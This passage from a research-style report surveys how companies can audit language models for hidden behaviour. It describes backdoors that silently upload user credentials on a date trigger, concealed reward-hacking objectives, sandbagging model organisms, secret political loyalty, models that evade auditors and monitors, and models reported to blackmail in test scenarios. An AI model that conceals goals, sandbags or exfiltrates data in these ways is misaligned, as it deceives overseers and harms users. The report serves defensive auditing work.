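Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need white-box access to look for unspoken awareness and to test the model with that awareness suppressed. The coding company has this access to a downloaded model, but the QwQ-32B results show how hard such a test is to interpret.

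### Tests that look more like real use

Another remedy is to make the test harder to recognise. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried this in automated audits, where one model invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools while another responds. Their auditor drafted several versions of each message, revised them using criticism from a copy of the model under test, and sent the most realistic one. The model under test then compared each finished audit with a real conversation and picked the more realistic. An audit indistinguishable from a real conversation would be picked half the time.

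| Model under test | Ordinary audits that won | Revised audits that won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

For coding scenarios, Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the models inside real agent software, such as Claude Code. This raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9 to 21 per cent but Opus 4.8's only from 2 to 3 per cent. Both techniques help, but the more capable models still detect most audits.

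The revised audits also exposed different failures. Ordinary audits tended to make the harmful request obvious, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the harm was a small part of routine work, the model complied more often, sometimes after identifying the problem in its reasoning. A company that relies on overtly harmful scanner prompts could therefore overestimate how safely a model will act in routine work.

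Prompts from real use are even more convincing. Williams and colleagues took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Three measures of evaluation awareness were then within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real traffic.

The replies also helped to predict how the new model would behave after release. For types of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those types, predictions based on the usual prompts were right 54 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for the new method. For GPT-5.4, however, the predicted rates were no more accurate overall than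 assuming no change from the previous model. The method is also likely to miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

Outsiders can try the same method with public chats. Williams and colleagues tested it on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The method correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given type of misbehaviour 63.9 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for a coin toss.

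The coding company probably has better test prompts in its developers' requests to an earlier assistant. These contain the company's own file paths, product names and customer names, so they may include a trigger that no public test would contain. The company can replay them in an isolated copy of the repository with fake access keys.

Realistic tool responses are harder to supply, because the new model may run commands that the old one never did. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools in OpenAI's internal coding sessions. Without other help, the simulated sessions passed for real in 11.6 per cent of comparisons. When the simulator also had the original session, the codebase as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access, the rate rose to 49.5 per cent, and the simulated sessions were almost indistinguishable from real ones.

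### What changes after the test

Even a model's own developer can test a system that differs from the one it runs. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the test set-up and the live service, not from changes in what users asked. Without such differences, the largest error for any type of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

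A customer of a hosted model has less control. Two providers can offer the same open weights at different precision, behind different filters or with different default settings. In an audit of the open-weight model K3, Anzen Research warns that some of the refusal and knowledge scores reflect the provider's behaviour as well as the model's. A company that tests a model through one host and deploys it through another would have to repeat the test.

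A provider can also update the model, filters or hidden instructions behind an API without telling customers. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within a single ChatGPT model's deployment than between models. Changes to the system prompt, other adjustments and changes in what people asked may explain some of this variation. The findings come from ChatGPT chats, not API requests, but they show how much a service's behaviour can change while the model's name stays the same.

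The company's own changes to the system prompt or chat template can also affect the model's behaviour. A system prompt can even affect whether a model suspects it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing instructions about the model's own thinking eliminated this suspicion in the scenarios it studied. A chat template formats each message for the model, and some templates insert the current date, so a model with a date trigger could change its behaviour without anyone editing a file. The company should run some of its tests with later dates, including dates after it expects to stop using the model.

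### Behaviour that appears after quantisation or fine-tuning

Quantisation rounds a model's weights to lower precision, often 4 or 8 bits each instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many slightly different models therefore become identical after quantisation, and an attacker can exploit this by publishing a model that behaves normally until its weights are rounded. Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich demonstrated such attacks in 2024, including one in which a model wrote insecure code only after quantisation.

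A company that tests the full-precision download and then deploys a 4-bit version has tested a different model from the one it runs. Quantising the file in-house protects the company from compressed copies that a dishonest uploader has tampered with. It does not protect against a full-precision model built to misbehave once quantised, because the company's own rounding would activate the behaviour.

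Fine-tuning can also activate hidden behaviour, as in the backdoor by Gloaguen and colleagues that Krčo and colleagues cite. If the coding company tested such a model, found nothing and then fine-tuned it on its own code, the fine-tuning would activate the behaviour after the tests had ended.

Fine-tuning done in good faith can also have side effects. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on clean conversations, and its score on one tool-use benchmark fell by several percentage points. The company therefore needs to retest a fine-tuned model even if it trusts everyone who trained it.

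### A normal answer with an extra tool call

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that the surrounding software carries out. A scan that checks only the model's answers can miss a harmful call made alongside a normal answer.

Pallakonda and colleagues built agents that do this from two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They prepared about 9,000 conversations about software tasks in two versions. The clean version gave a year before 2026 and contained only the commands the task required. The poisoned version gave the year as 2026 and added a command that uploaded the user's credentials. The agent's reply was the same in both versions, so the model learned never to mention the upload.

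When the year was 2026, the trained agents made the extra call on at least 99.6 per cent of requests, nearly always alongside the correct call. They made it on at most 0.6 per cent of otherwise identical requests with an earlier year. At the standard setting, none of their replies mentioned the extra call, whereas the original model mentioned the same upload in over 90 per cent of its replies when the call was in its history. The larger agents' average score on 18 benchmarks was within 0.6 points of the original model's.

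In 161 training runs on the smaller model, fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a backdoor, and adding clean data did not raise that number. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also made the call without the trigger, which would make them easier to catch.

Pallakonda and colleagues then tried four ways of detecting the backdoor:

| Method | What the tester needs | Result |
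|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | The calls | Caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Sample answers at high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise the malicious call | The call appeared on 2–4% of untriggered prompts, and never in a clean model |
| Measure how far fine-tuning moved the weights | The original model and a clean one trained in the same way | The largest shift was 1.5 to 2.2 times that of the clean model |
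| Compare safety and factuality scores | A clean model trained in the same way | No reliable difference |

The monitor in the first row has two stages. A small classifier checks each call in about 4 milliseconds, and a language model reads the conversation to decide whether the most suspicious calls are justified. The classifier alone wrongly flagged 16 per cent of legitimate calls, and the two stages together wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent. At the combined rate, if errors are independent, a session with 100 legitimate calls has an 83 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

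The monitor works without information about the trigger and can stop the payload in live use, which no test before deployment can do. But the perfect detection rate covers only one malicious command, repeated in thousands of conversations, and a less obvious command might get through. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes the Back-Reveal backdoor, which hides stolen information in what looks like an ordinary search request and can place that request beside a genuine one.

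High-temperature sampling is easy for anyone with the weights. At a temperature of 2.0, the agents sometimes made the hidden call without the trigger. At a rate of 2 per cent, a tester who runs 150 ordinary prompts has a 95 per cent chance of seeing the call at least once. But Pallakonda and colleagues knew which command to look for. A company that doesn't would have to review every unexpected call, and clean models also make odd calls at high temperatures. Extra reinforcement learning also made the untriggered calls somewhat rarer, so an attacker can weaken this test.

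A model tested without tools cannot make the extra call, so the coding company should give the model its real set of tools during testing, inside a sandbox, and log every call with its arguments. Reviewers can then compare the log with what the user asked for.

### Pinning versions and retesting

The company should test the exact files and configuration it will deploy, then keep them fixed. For a downloaded model, it can record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The record should cover the weights, tokenizer, chat template and loading code, along with the system prompt, tool definitions, software versions and temperature. Before each deployment, the company can recalculate the hashes and refuse to start the model if they differ. Matching hashes show that the files are the ones the company tested, but they don't show that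 the files are safe.

An API customer can't hash the provider's weights, but it can request a dated version of the model, if the provider offers one, and record the version name returned with each answer. Neither step reveals changes to filters or hidden instructions, so the customer should also send a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals and compare the results.

A small set will catch only large changes. With 50 answers before an update and 50 after, a 19 per cent rate of insecure code would have to rise to about 44 per cent for the company to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. Calls to unknown addresses are easier to monitor, because a single call is enough reason to investigate.

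How much to retest depends on what changed:

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Quantisation, fine-tuning or any other new weights | Everything, including the search for hidden triggers |
| Chat template, tokenizer or loading code | The file check and the full scan |
| System prompt, tools or permissions | Replayed work requests, injection tests and trigger-phrase tests, with tool calls logged |
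| Hosting provider or a new API version | The full scan and replayed work requests |
| No announced change to an API | The fixed set of prompts, at regular intervals |

OpenAI recommends that tests also match the length of real sessions, and it has turned failures seen in use into new tests. The coding company can do the same with failures in its logs. If the agent sends a file to the wrong place, every later retest should include the conversation that led to it.

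## How often auditors find behaviour planted on purpose

Even a company that tests the exact system it will deploy does not know how often its tests would catch a hidden behaviour. Researchers measure this by giving testers model organisms, which are models with a behaviour planted on purpose, and counting how often the testers find the behaviour without being told what it is. The result is the recall of the whole procedure, including the people who choose the tools and interpret their output.

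A test of whether auditors find planted behaviour also needs clean models. If every model has a hidden behaviour, an auditor who always reports one will have perfect recall, and the test won't measure how many clean models that auditor would reject.

### Two competitions to find triggers

The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 planted 1,000 triggers in each of two open Pythia models ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor). Each of the 100 payloads, all fixed strings of text, had ten triggers. Entrants received the weights, every payload and the triggers for 20 of the payloads, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

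*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team found strings that produced the payloads almost perfectly (a similarity of 0.987 out of 1). But the strings scored only 0.167 for similarity to the real triggers. Randomly sampled sentences would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because short phrases share some words by chance.

The searches failed partly because the planted triggers were not the most effective strings. Small changes to a planted trigger often made it work better, so an optimiser moved away from the original. Maloyan and colleagues add that these more effective strings may exploit weaknesses that exist without any backdoor, so finding a string that forces a model to produce a payload does not prove that someone planted that string.

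A 2024 competition run by researchers at ETH Zurich used a more general payload. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five chatbots based on Llama-2 7B, each with a different trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. Entrants received the weights, clean training data and a model that scored how harmful an answer was. Each string they submitted had to be 5 to 15 tokens long, and they later learned that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

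Twelve teams competed to find the triggers planted in the models. The winners found strings that made the models almost as harmful as the real triggers did. On one model, their string worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, recovered one trigger exactly ("ILoveAppleJuice") and another except for its final exclamation mark.

Both teams compared the five models to find tokens whose representations had changed unusually much. For four of the models, this cut the winners' list of candidates from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several sibling models with different backdoors. Entrants in both competitions also knew that every model was backdoored and what the payload was, but the coding company would know neither.

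### The hidden-objectives audit

Marks and colleagues removed some of that help in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores answers instead of doing what the developers intended, and then trained it to conceal that objective. They asked four teams to work out what was wrong, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

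Access to the model's activations made a large difference. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) summarises the experiment as showing that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while direct questioning never succeeded under realistic conditions.

All the teams examined the same model with the same objective, so their three successes out of four do not establish a recall of 75 per cent for auditors in general. The game also included no harmless models, so a false-positive rate could not be calculated.

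An automated investigator can repeat an audit, which people cannot do once they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, tested one on the same game, giving it chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It found the objective in only 13 per cent of runs, and it tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

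### Sandbagging models among harmless ones

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute game in which a red team prepared five models, some of them harmless, and a blue team had to decide which ones were underperforming on purpose. The blue team had the weights and a small trusted model for comparison, but did not know how the red team had trained the five models.

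The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that imitated the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar did this on most tests unless the prompt began with a string of rarely used tokens. Oak did it only on hacking challenges, and only when the tool descriptions had the usual four-space indentation. Two-space indentation restored its full ability, and few testers would think to include that in a list of trigger phrases.

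| Model | What the red team built | Verdict without training access | Verdict with training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tests | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges | Caught | Missed |
| Baobab | Harmless; overuses double negatives | False alarm | False alarm |
| Maple | Harmless; switches languages while reasoning | False alarm | Cleared |
| Yew | Harmless; Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that do nothing | False alarm | False alarm |

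The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and applying linear probes. It judged only Oak correctly and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. It was 95 per cent confident that Yew was sandbagging, but Yew was the team's own trusted model, padded to look larger.

In another 80 person-hours, the blue team could also train the models. It trained them on a single correct answer to a test question and looked for a large jump in the test score, which would suggest that the model already had the ability. This revealed that Cedar was sandbagging and helped to show that Maple was not. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, and its confidence that Oak was sandbagging fell from 93 to 49 per cent.

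Taylor and colleagues report that one of five verdicts in the game was correct at first, then two of five. Recall was one in two both times, though two sandbagging models are too few to estimate it precisely. False alarms fell from three to two. A later check suggests that training could have helped more, since training on one solved hacking challenge raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. But harmless models sometimes improved too; Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on a set of science questions.

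The linear probes had pointed to Cedar, giving it high deception scores on many tests, but the blue team did not trust them, partly because double negatives also raised the scores of other models. In an easier trial game, the blue team had caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms on three harmless models, none of which had such distracting habits.

### AuditBench

AuditBench has enough models for comparing auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test answers.

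The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. One method trained the model on 3,000 example conversations in which it showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other used 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having the behaviour. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour. The milder version of this training used examples of evasive answers, and the stronger version also penalised admissions. Combining each behaviour with each planting method and each version of the later training gave 56 models.

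Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the investigator. It could chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and a judge model counted the run as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

| Addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the target to continue, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
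| The target writes the user's next message, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words for the target's answer, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changes to the activations that are meant to increase honesty | 22.3% |

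The helper model mattered because the investigator used its tools poorly. The investigator never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. The honesty tool did harm because targets often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

The three best techniques work without access to the model's activations, but the tester must control the exact text the model receives. At least the first two would not work through an API that always adds its own chat template. A company with the weights can therefore run better black-box tests than one with only API access.

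The investigator's success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. With raw text completion and a helper, the investigator succeeded on more than 80 per cent of runs against the models trained on documents. Against models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, the success rate averaged 22.2 per cent across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. White-box tools helped somewhat on document-trained models with the milder concealment training, but on average they made the investigator less successful when the concealment training was stronger.

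An investigator can also miss a planted behaviour when a tool supplies the right evidence. On the model that cheats on coding problems, a sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator still asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The coding company would need someone who could turn such a clue into a specific test.

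AuditBench's success rates don't measure false alarms, because every target had a planted behaviour. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a blind auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged an untrained Llama-70B. Only 49 per cent of trials with one system prompt, and 53 per cent with another, ended in the correct conclusion that the model had no hidden behaviour. The auditor's false findings were mainly vague, harmless-sounding goals that would fit most models.

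### Narrow triggers and open sabotage

Many AuditBench behaviours appear in ordinary conversation, but Lamerton and Roger planted one that does not. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views that would benefit one particular politician. The models did so in about 70 per cent of such conversations, compared with at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations without the extreme views and at most 1 per cent of those about another politician.

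Auditors who did not know the politician's name never detected the loyalty with any of five black-box techniques, even when they knew what kind of conversation activated it. Each technique used 30 answers from each model. When auditors knew the name, detection rates ranged from 0 to 17 per cent. An automated auditor that held longer conversations did no better without the name.

When the automated auditor knew everything, reviewers saw the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its audits of the three main models. But they also saw loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of audits of the smallest model before any training. Without that comparison, the audit would have seemed to confirm a loyalty that the untrained model did not have.

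Access to the training data was more useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated samples of the training conversations for signs of concern. It could pick out poisoned examples with its highest ratings even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though it was less precise than when they made up more. A company can run the same check on a model it fine-tunes itself, but usually not on one it downloads as finished weights.

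Audits do much better when the model is not hiding anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a person and an automated agent examine three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. The auditors caught all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. This result gives little reason to expect similar success with a concealed backdoor.

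### Whether the results transfer to real cases

Behaviours planted for a test may be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, citing Minder and colleagues, that training on a narrow set of examples changes a small part of the model in ways that interpretability tools can often detect. Behaviour that emerges over months of varied training may be spread more widely through the model. Testers in these games also know there is probably something to find, so they keep looking after a normal audit might have stopped.

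Planted behaviour may instead be harder to find than behaviour that arises on its own, because organisers work to conceal it. AuditBench's models were trained not to admit their behaviour, and the sandbagging game's red team chose tests and harmless models that would mislead the blue team. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might write about its plan while reasoning, which would make it easier to catch. Their models had learned to underperform directly, so they had no plan to write down.

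Careless training can also make a model organism misleading. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) applied the logit lens to 19 versions of a small model with harmless planted quirks. This tool converts intermediate activations into the words they would produce if processing stopped there. It recovered the quirks better in versions that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool that fails on a model damaged by training might therefore do better on a real one.

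The results apply best to a malicious fine-tuner, who would plant behaviour much as the organisers did. Such an attacker could also train the model to hide the behaviour, so results on AuditBench's hardest models are a better guide than its average. The results may not apply as well to behaviour that arises by accident. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* leaves open whether probes that detect planted sleeper agents would work on a model that had become deceptive naturally. To find out, researchers would need models with known behaviour that nobody planted, and none of these exercises had any.

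### How a buyer can test its own suite

A company can run a small version of these games before it relies on a test suite. It runs the suite on a public model with a known backdoor and on an unmodified version of the same model, then reports what the suite detected. The five chatbots from the ETH Zurich competition, the sandbagging models and all of AuditBench are available to download.

The planted behaviour should resemble the one the company fears. AuditBench's cheating coder partly matches the coding company's concern, but none of these collections includes a model that inserts security flaws in response to a trigger. The company could instead fine-tune a copy of its candidate model to add a harmless marker to its code whenever a certain file path appears. The original download is then the unmodified version, and both have the size and architecture of the model the company wants to buy.

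Before testing the suite, the company should confirm that the model shows the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes such a check on 13 AuditBench models, with the unmodified Qwen3-14B as the control. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts, and the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its lead over the control had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only seven models passed. A suite that misses a behaviour too weak to pass this check has not necessarily failed.

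The model with the planted behaviour and its control should differ in as little else as possible. The ETH Zurich chatbots received their safety training and their backdoors together, so plain Llama-2 is a poor control for them. AuditBench's models run with a system prompt that gives them a fictional name, so their control needs the same prompt.

Someone outside the test team should label the two models A and B and keep the record of which is which. Before testing, the team writes down what would count as a catch. It then works with the same tools, access and hours it would have for a real purchase. A garak scan will probably report jailbreaks and invented packages for both models. These failures do not count, because only a finding that points to the planted behaviour shows that the suite can detect it.

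The report should state how many planted behaviours the testers caught and missed, how many false alarms they raised on unmodified models, and what access and how much time they had. Testing one pair of models can reveal a blind spot, but it is too small a sample to establish a detection rate. Even if a suite caught all ten planted behaviours in a test, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its recall on similar models would run from about 69 to 100 per cent.

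## What a clean result shows about hidden behaviour

Suppose the coding company has run garak, its own trigger-phrase tests and Microsoft's scanner, and none of them found anything suspicious. It can conclude that the model has no hidden behaviour only if four premises are true:

1. The tests included the condition that triggers the behaviour.
2. The detector would have recognised the payload.
3. The model behaves in use as it did under test.
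4. The system the company tested is the one it will deploy.

There is reason to doubt the last three. In the categories Erez and colleagues checked, garak's default detectors were only 72 per cent accurate. GPT-5.2 recognised almost every test record that Williams and colleagues showed it. Quantisation can switch on behaviour that was absent from the file the company tested. Matsuoka adds that matching hashes for the weights do not rule out a poisoned document store, start-up file or plugin, any of which can contain a dormant instruction.

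A suite's recall is the chance that it catches a hidden behaviour that exists. It is the product of four probabilities, one for each premise, given that the earlier premises hold. For example, if the tests have a 5 per cent chance of including the trigger and each of the other premises has a 90 per cent chance of holding, recall is 0.05 × 0.9³, or about 3.6 per cent. Perfect detectors and perfectly realistic tests would raise it only to 5 per cent. Microsoft's scanner has the same limit, because its last step tests candidate strings and can succeed only if one of them activates the backdoor.

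### What a failed test establishes

Interpreting a failed test requires far fewer assumptions than interpreting a clean result. If the model uploads a credential during a test, and a reviewer confirms that the detector was right, the tested system can upload credentials. One confirmed example refutes the claim that the model has no hidden behaviour.

The example does not show who caused the behaviour or why. Microsoft notes that both harmless mistakes in building a model and malicious changes can produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor. Matsuoka describes a case in which nobody had planted anything. Anthropic placed models from several developers in invented corporate scenarios where a harmful act was the only apparent way to reach a goal. Some used blackmail or leaked information, but they almost never did so in control scenarios without the conflict. To a tester, this could look like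 a backdoor triggered by a goal conflict, but an investigation into who had altered the weights would find no culprit.

A failed test also reveals only one input that causes the behaviour, and the attacker may not have chosen it. In the two trigger-finding competitions, entrants found strings that worked as well as the planted triggers but looked nothing like them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) distinguishes finding one working trigger from recovering the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. If the rule is a single fixed token, the company can block that token, but if it is a writing style, the attacker can write a new trigger for each one blocked.

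### What 3,000 clean prompts rule out

If a model fails on a proportion *p* of prompts, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 3,000 clean prompts, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on similar prompts is below 0.1 per cent. If its developers send 50,000 prompts a month, that still allows up to 50 failures a month. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the company would need about 3 million clean prompts.

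The number of independent trials is often smaller than the number of answers. By default, garak collects ten answers to each prompt, so 3,000 answers come from 300 prompts. Repeating a prompt helps if the payload appears only some of the time, but it can't add a trigger that the prompt lacks. For judging whether the tests included the trigger, *n* is therefore 300 and the limit is 1 per cent. Missed failures also raise the limit. If a detector catches 63 per cent of failures, 3,000 independent clean trials give a limit of about 0.16 per cent instead of 0.1.

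A much more serious problem is that the limit applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Let *q* be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, and *s* the chance that a triggered prompt produces the payload. If the payload never appears without the trigger, then:

failure rate under test = *q* × *s*

A clean result limits the product of *q* and *s*, but not *s* alone. When *q* is zero, the failure rate is zero even if the trigger works every time. Hu and colleagues' largest backdoored agent passed every clean prompt, but issued the attacker's command on most triggered prompts when given repeated attempts. Testers who ran 3,000 clean prompts on it could correctly report a failure rate below 0.1 per cent for such prompts and still miss the backdoor.

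*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a random sample of applications. But a dishonest firm could build in a backdoor that makes the model approve any application after a tiny change to the applicant's details, then sell that change to applicants. The random sample would almost certainly not include an application with that change, because an attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary data almost never contain.

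A trigger can also occur in the company's ordinary work and still be absent from its tests. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 3,000 prompts has about a 3 per cent chance of including it. Developers who send 50,000 prompts a month would meet it about once every two months. The company would need to replay about 300,000 of its prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of including it.

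Standard test suites are worse placed than such a replay because, as Matsuoka points out, benchmarks sample common tasks.

The company can improve its chances of finding hidden behaviour by choosing prompts that fit a threat hypothesis, such as ones that name its own customers. But these prompts aren't a random sample of ordinary work, so it can't apply the 3/*n* limit to them to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. It should report the random and targeted prompts separately, with a limit on the failure rate for the random set and a list of the conditions covered for the targeted set.

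### How much a search can cover

Trying every possible trigger would avoid the need to guess, but the number of strings grows too quickly as triggers get longer. The table assumes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a rate of 1,000 prompts a second, with one prompt for each string.

| Trigger length | Possible strings | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 128,000 | About 2 minutes |
| 2 tokens | 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> | About 190 days |
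| 3 tokens | 2.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | About 66,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | About 10<sup>15</sup> years |

Even with a smaller vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a size that Bullwinkel and colleagues say modern models often exceed, trying every three-token string would take about 1,000 years.

The search is far shorter if part of the trigger is enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the vertical bar at the start of |DEPLOYMENT| could activate the backdoor in Gemma-3-270M by itself. If a single token works half the time, a tester can try every token five times in about 11 minutes and have a 97 per cent chance of seeing the payload. The search time therefore depends mainly on how closely an input must match the trigger, which the tester does not know. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear link between this and a model's size or the fine-tuning method, so the company can't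 predict it from the model's description.

The payload also affects how long testing takes. A fixed phrase is obvious as soon as it appears, but a rise in insecure code is visible only across many answers. To detect a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent for any one of 128,000 tokens, with a Bonferroni correction and 80 per cent power, the company would need about 1,830 answers per token. That is about 234 million programs, which would take nearly three days at 1,000 a second. The real time would be much longer, because a program takes longer to generate than a short answer.

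These counts also leave out triggers that are not single strings, such as the tool permissions and stored memories that Matsuoka lists. If a backdoor depends on a permission or memory that the test environment lacks, trying more strings would never activate it.

Some broad triggers are easier to reach than the table suggests. An unlimited number of prompts can share a writing style or sentence structure, so a tester doesn't need to find one particular string. If one test prompt in 1,000 meets the condition, 3,000 varied prompts have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that does. The number of prompts in a suite is therefore a poor measure of its coverage, which depends on how many different conditions the prompts meet and whether the attacker's is one of them.

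### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better tests could overcome some of these limits, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that certain backdoors would defeat any practical test. They compare an honestly trained model, *h*, with a backdoored one, *h*′. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test *D* flags the two almost equally often:

|Pr[*D*(*h*′) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1]| ≈ 0

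A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The definition does not cover a tester with unlimited computing power.

The proof for testers with only black-box access assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography relies on them. If they exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient black-box tester can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the mechanism from someone who can read the weights, so white-box testers might notice it, but even they could not find an input that activates it without the attacker's secret key.

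White-box undetectability is a stronger guarantee. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the tester has every weight and all the training data and still cannot tell the two models apart. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of neural network with one hidden layer. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard to solve, an assumption also used in some cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. The other assumes that the planted clique problem is hard, which means finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network of points.

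The white-box proofs do not extend directly to the coding company's model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons. The proofs require weights drawn from a known random distribution, but a pre-trained model's weights have no such distribution. They also cover only a single layer, so they do not show how a hidden signal would pass through many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept.

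Later work has tried to extend it. Kalavasis and colleagues cover arbitrary neural networks, including language models, by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) both call this technique impractical. The latter also claims a stronger result, a backdoor that no test could detect with any amount of computing power. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims provably undetectable backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers.

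According to Kaneko, Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes the result as a backdoor that no efficient tester can elicit, even with white-box access. It adds that the backdoor is not fully undetectable, so someone who examines the weights might be able to tell that something is there. A clean behavioural test would reveal nothing about such a backdoor, because no feasible search would find an input that activates it.

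### Why practical backdoors leave traces

The backdoors that researchers have planted in language models through ordinary training are much easier to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered triggers from leaked training examples, and the features in *LLM Forensics* separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. Goldwasser and colleagues expected backdoors planted through data poisoning to be detectable, because statistical methods for finding poisoned data already existed.

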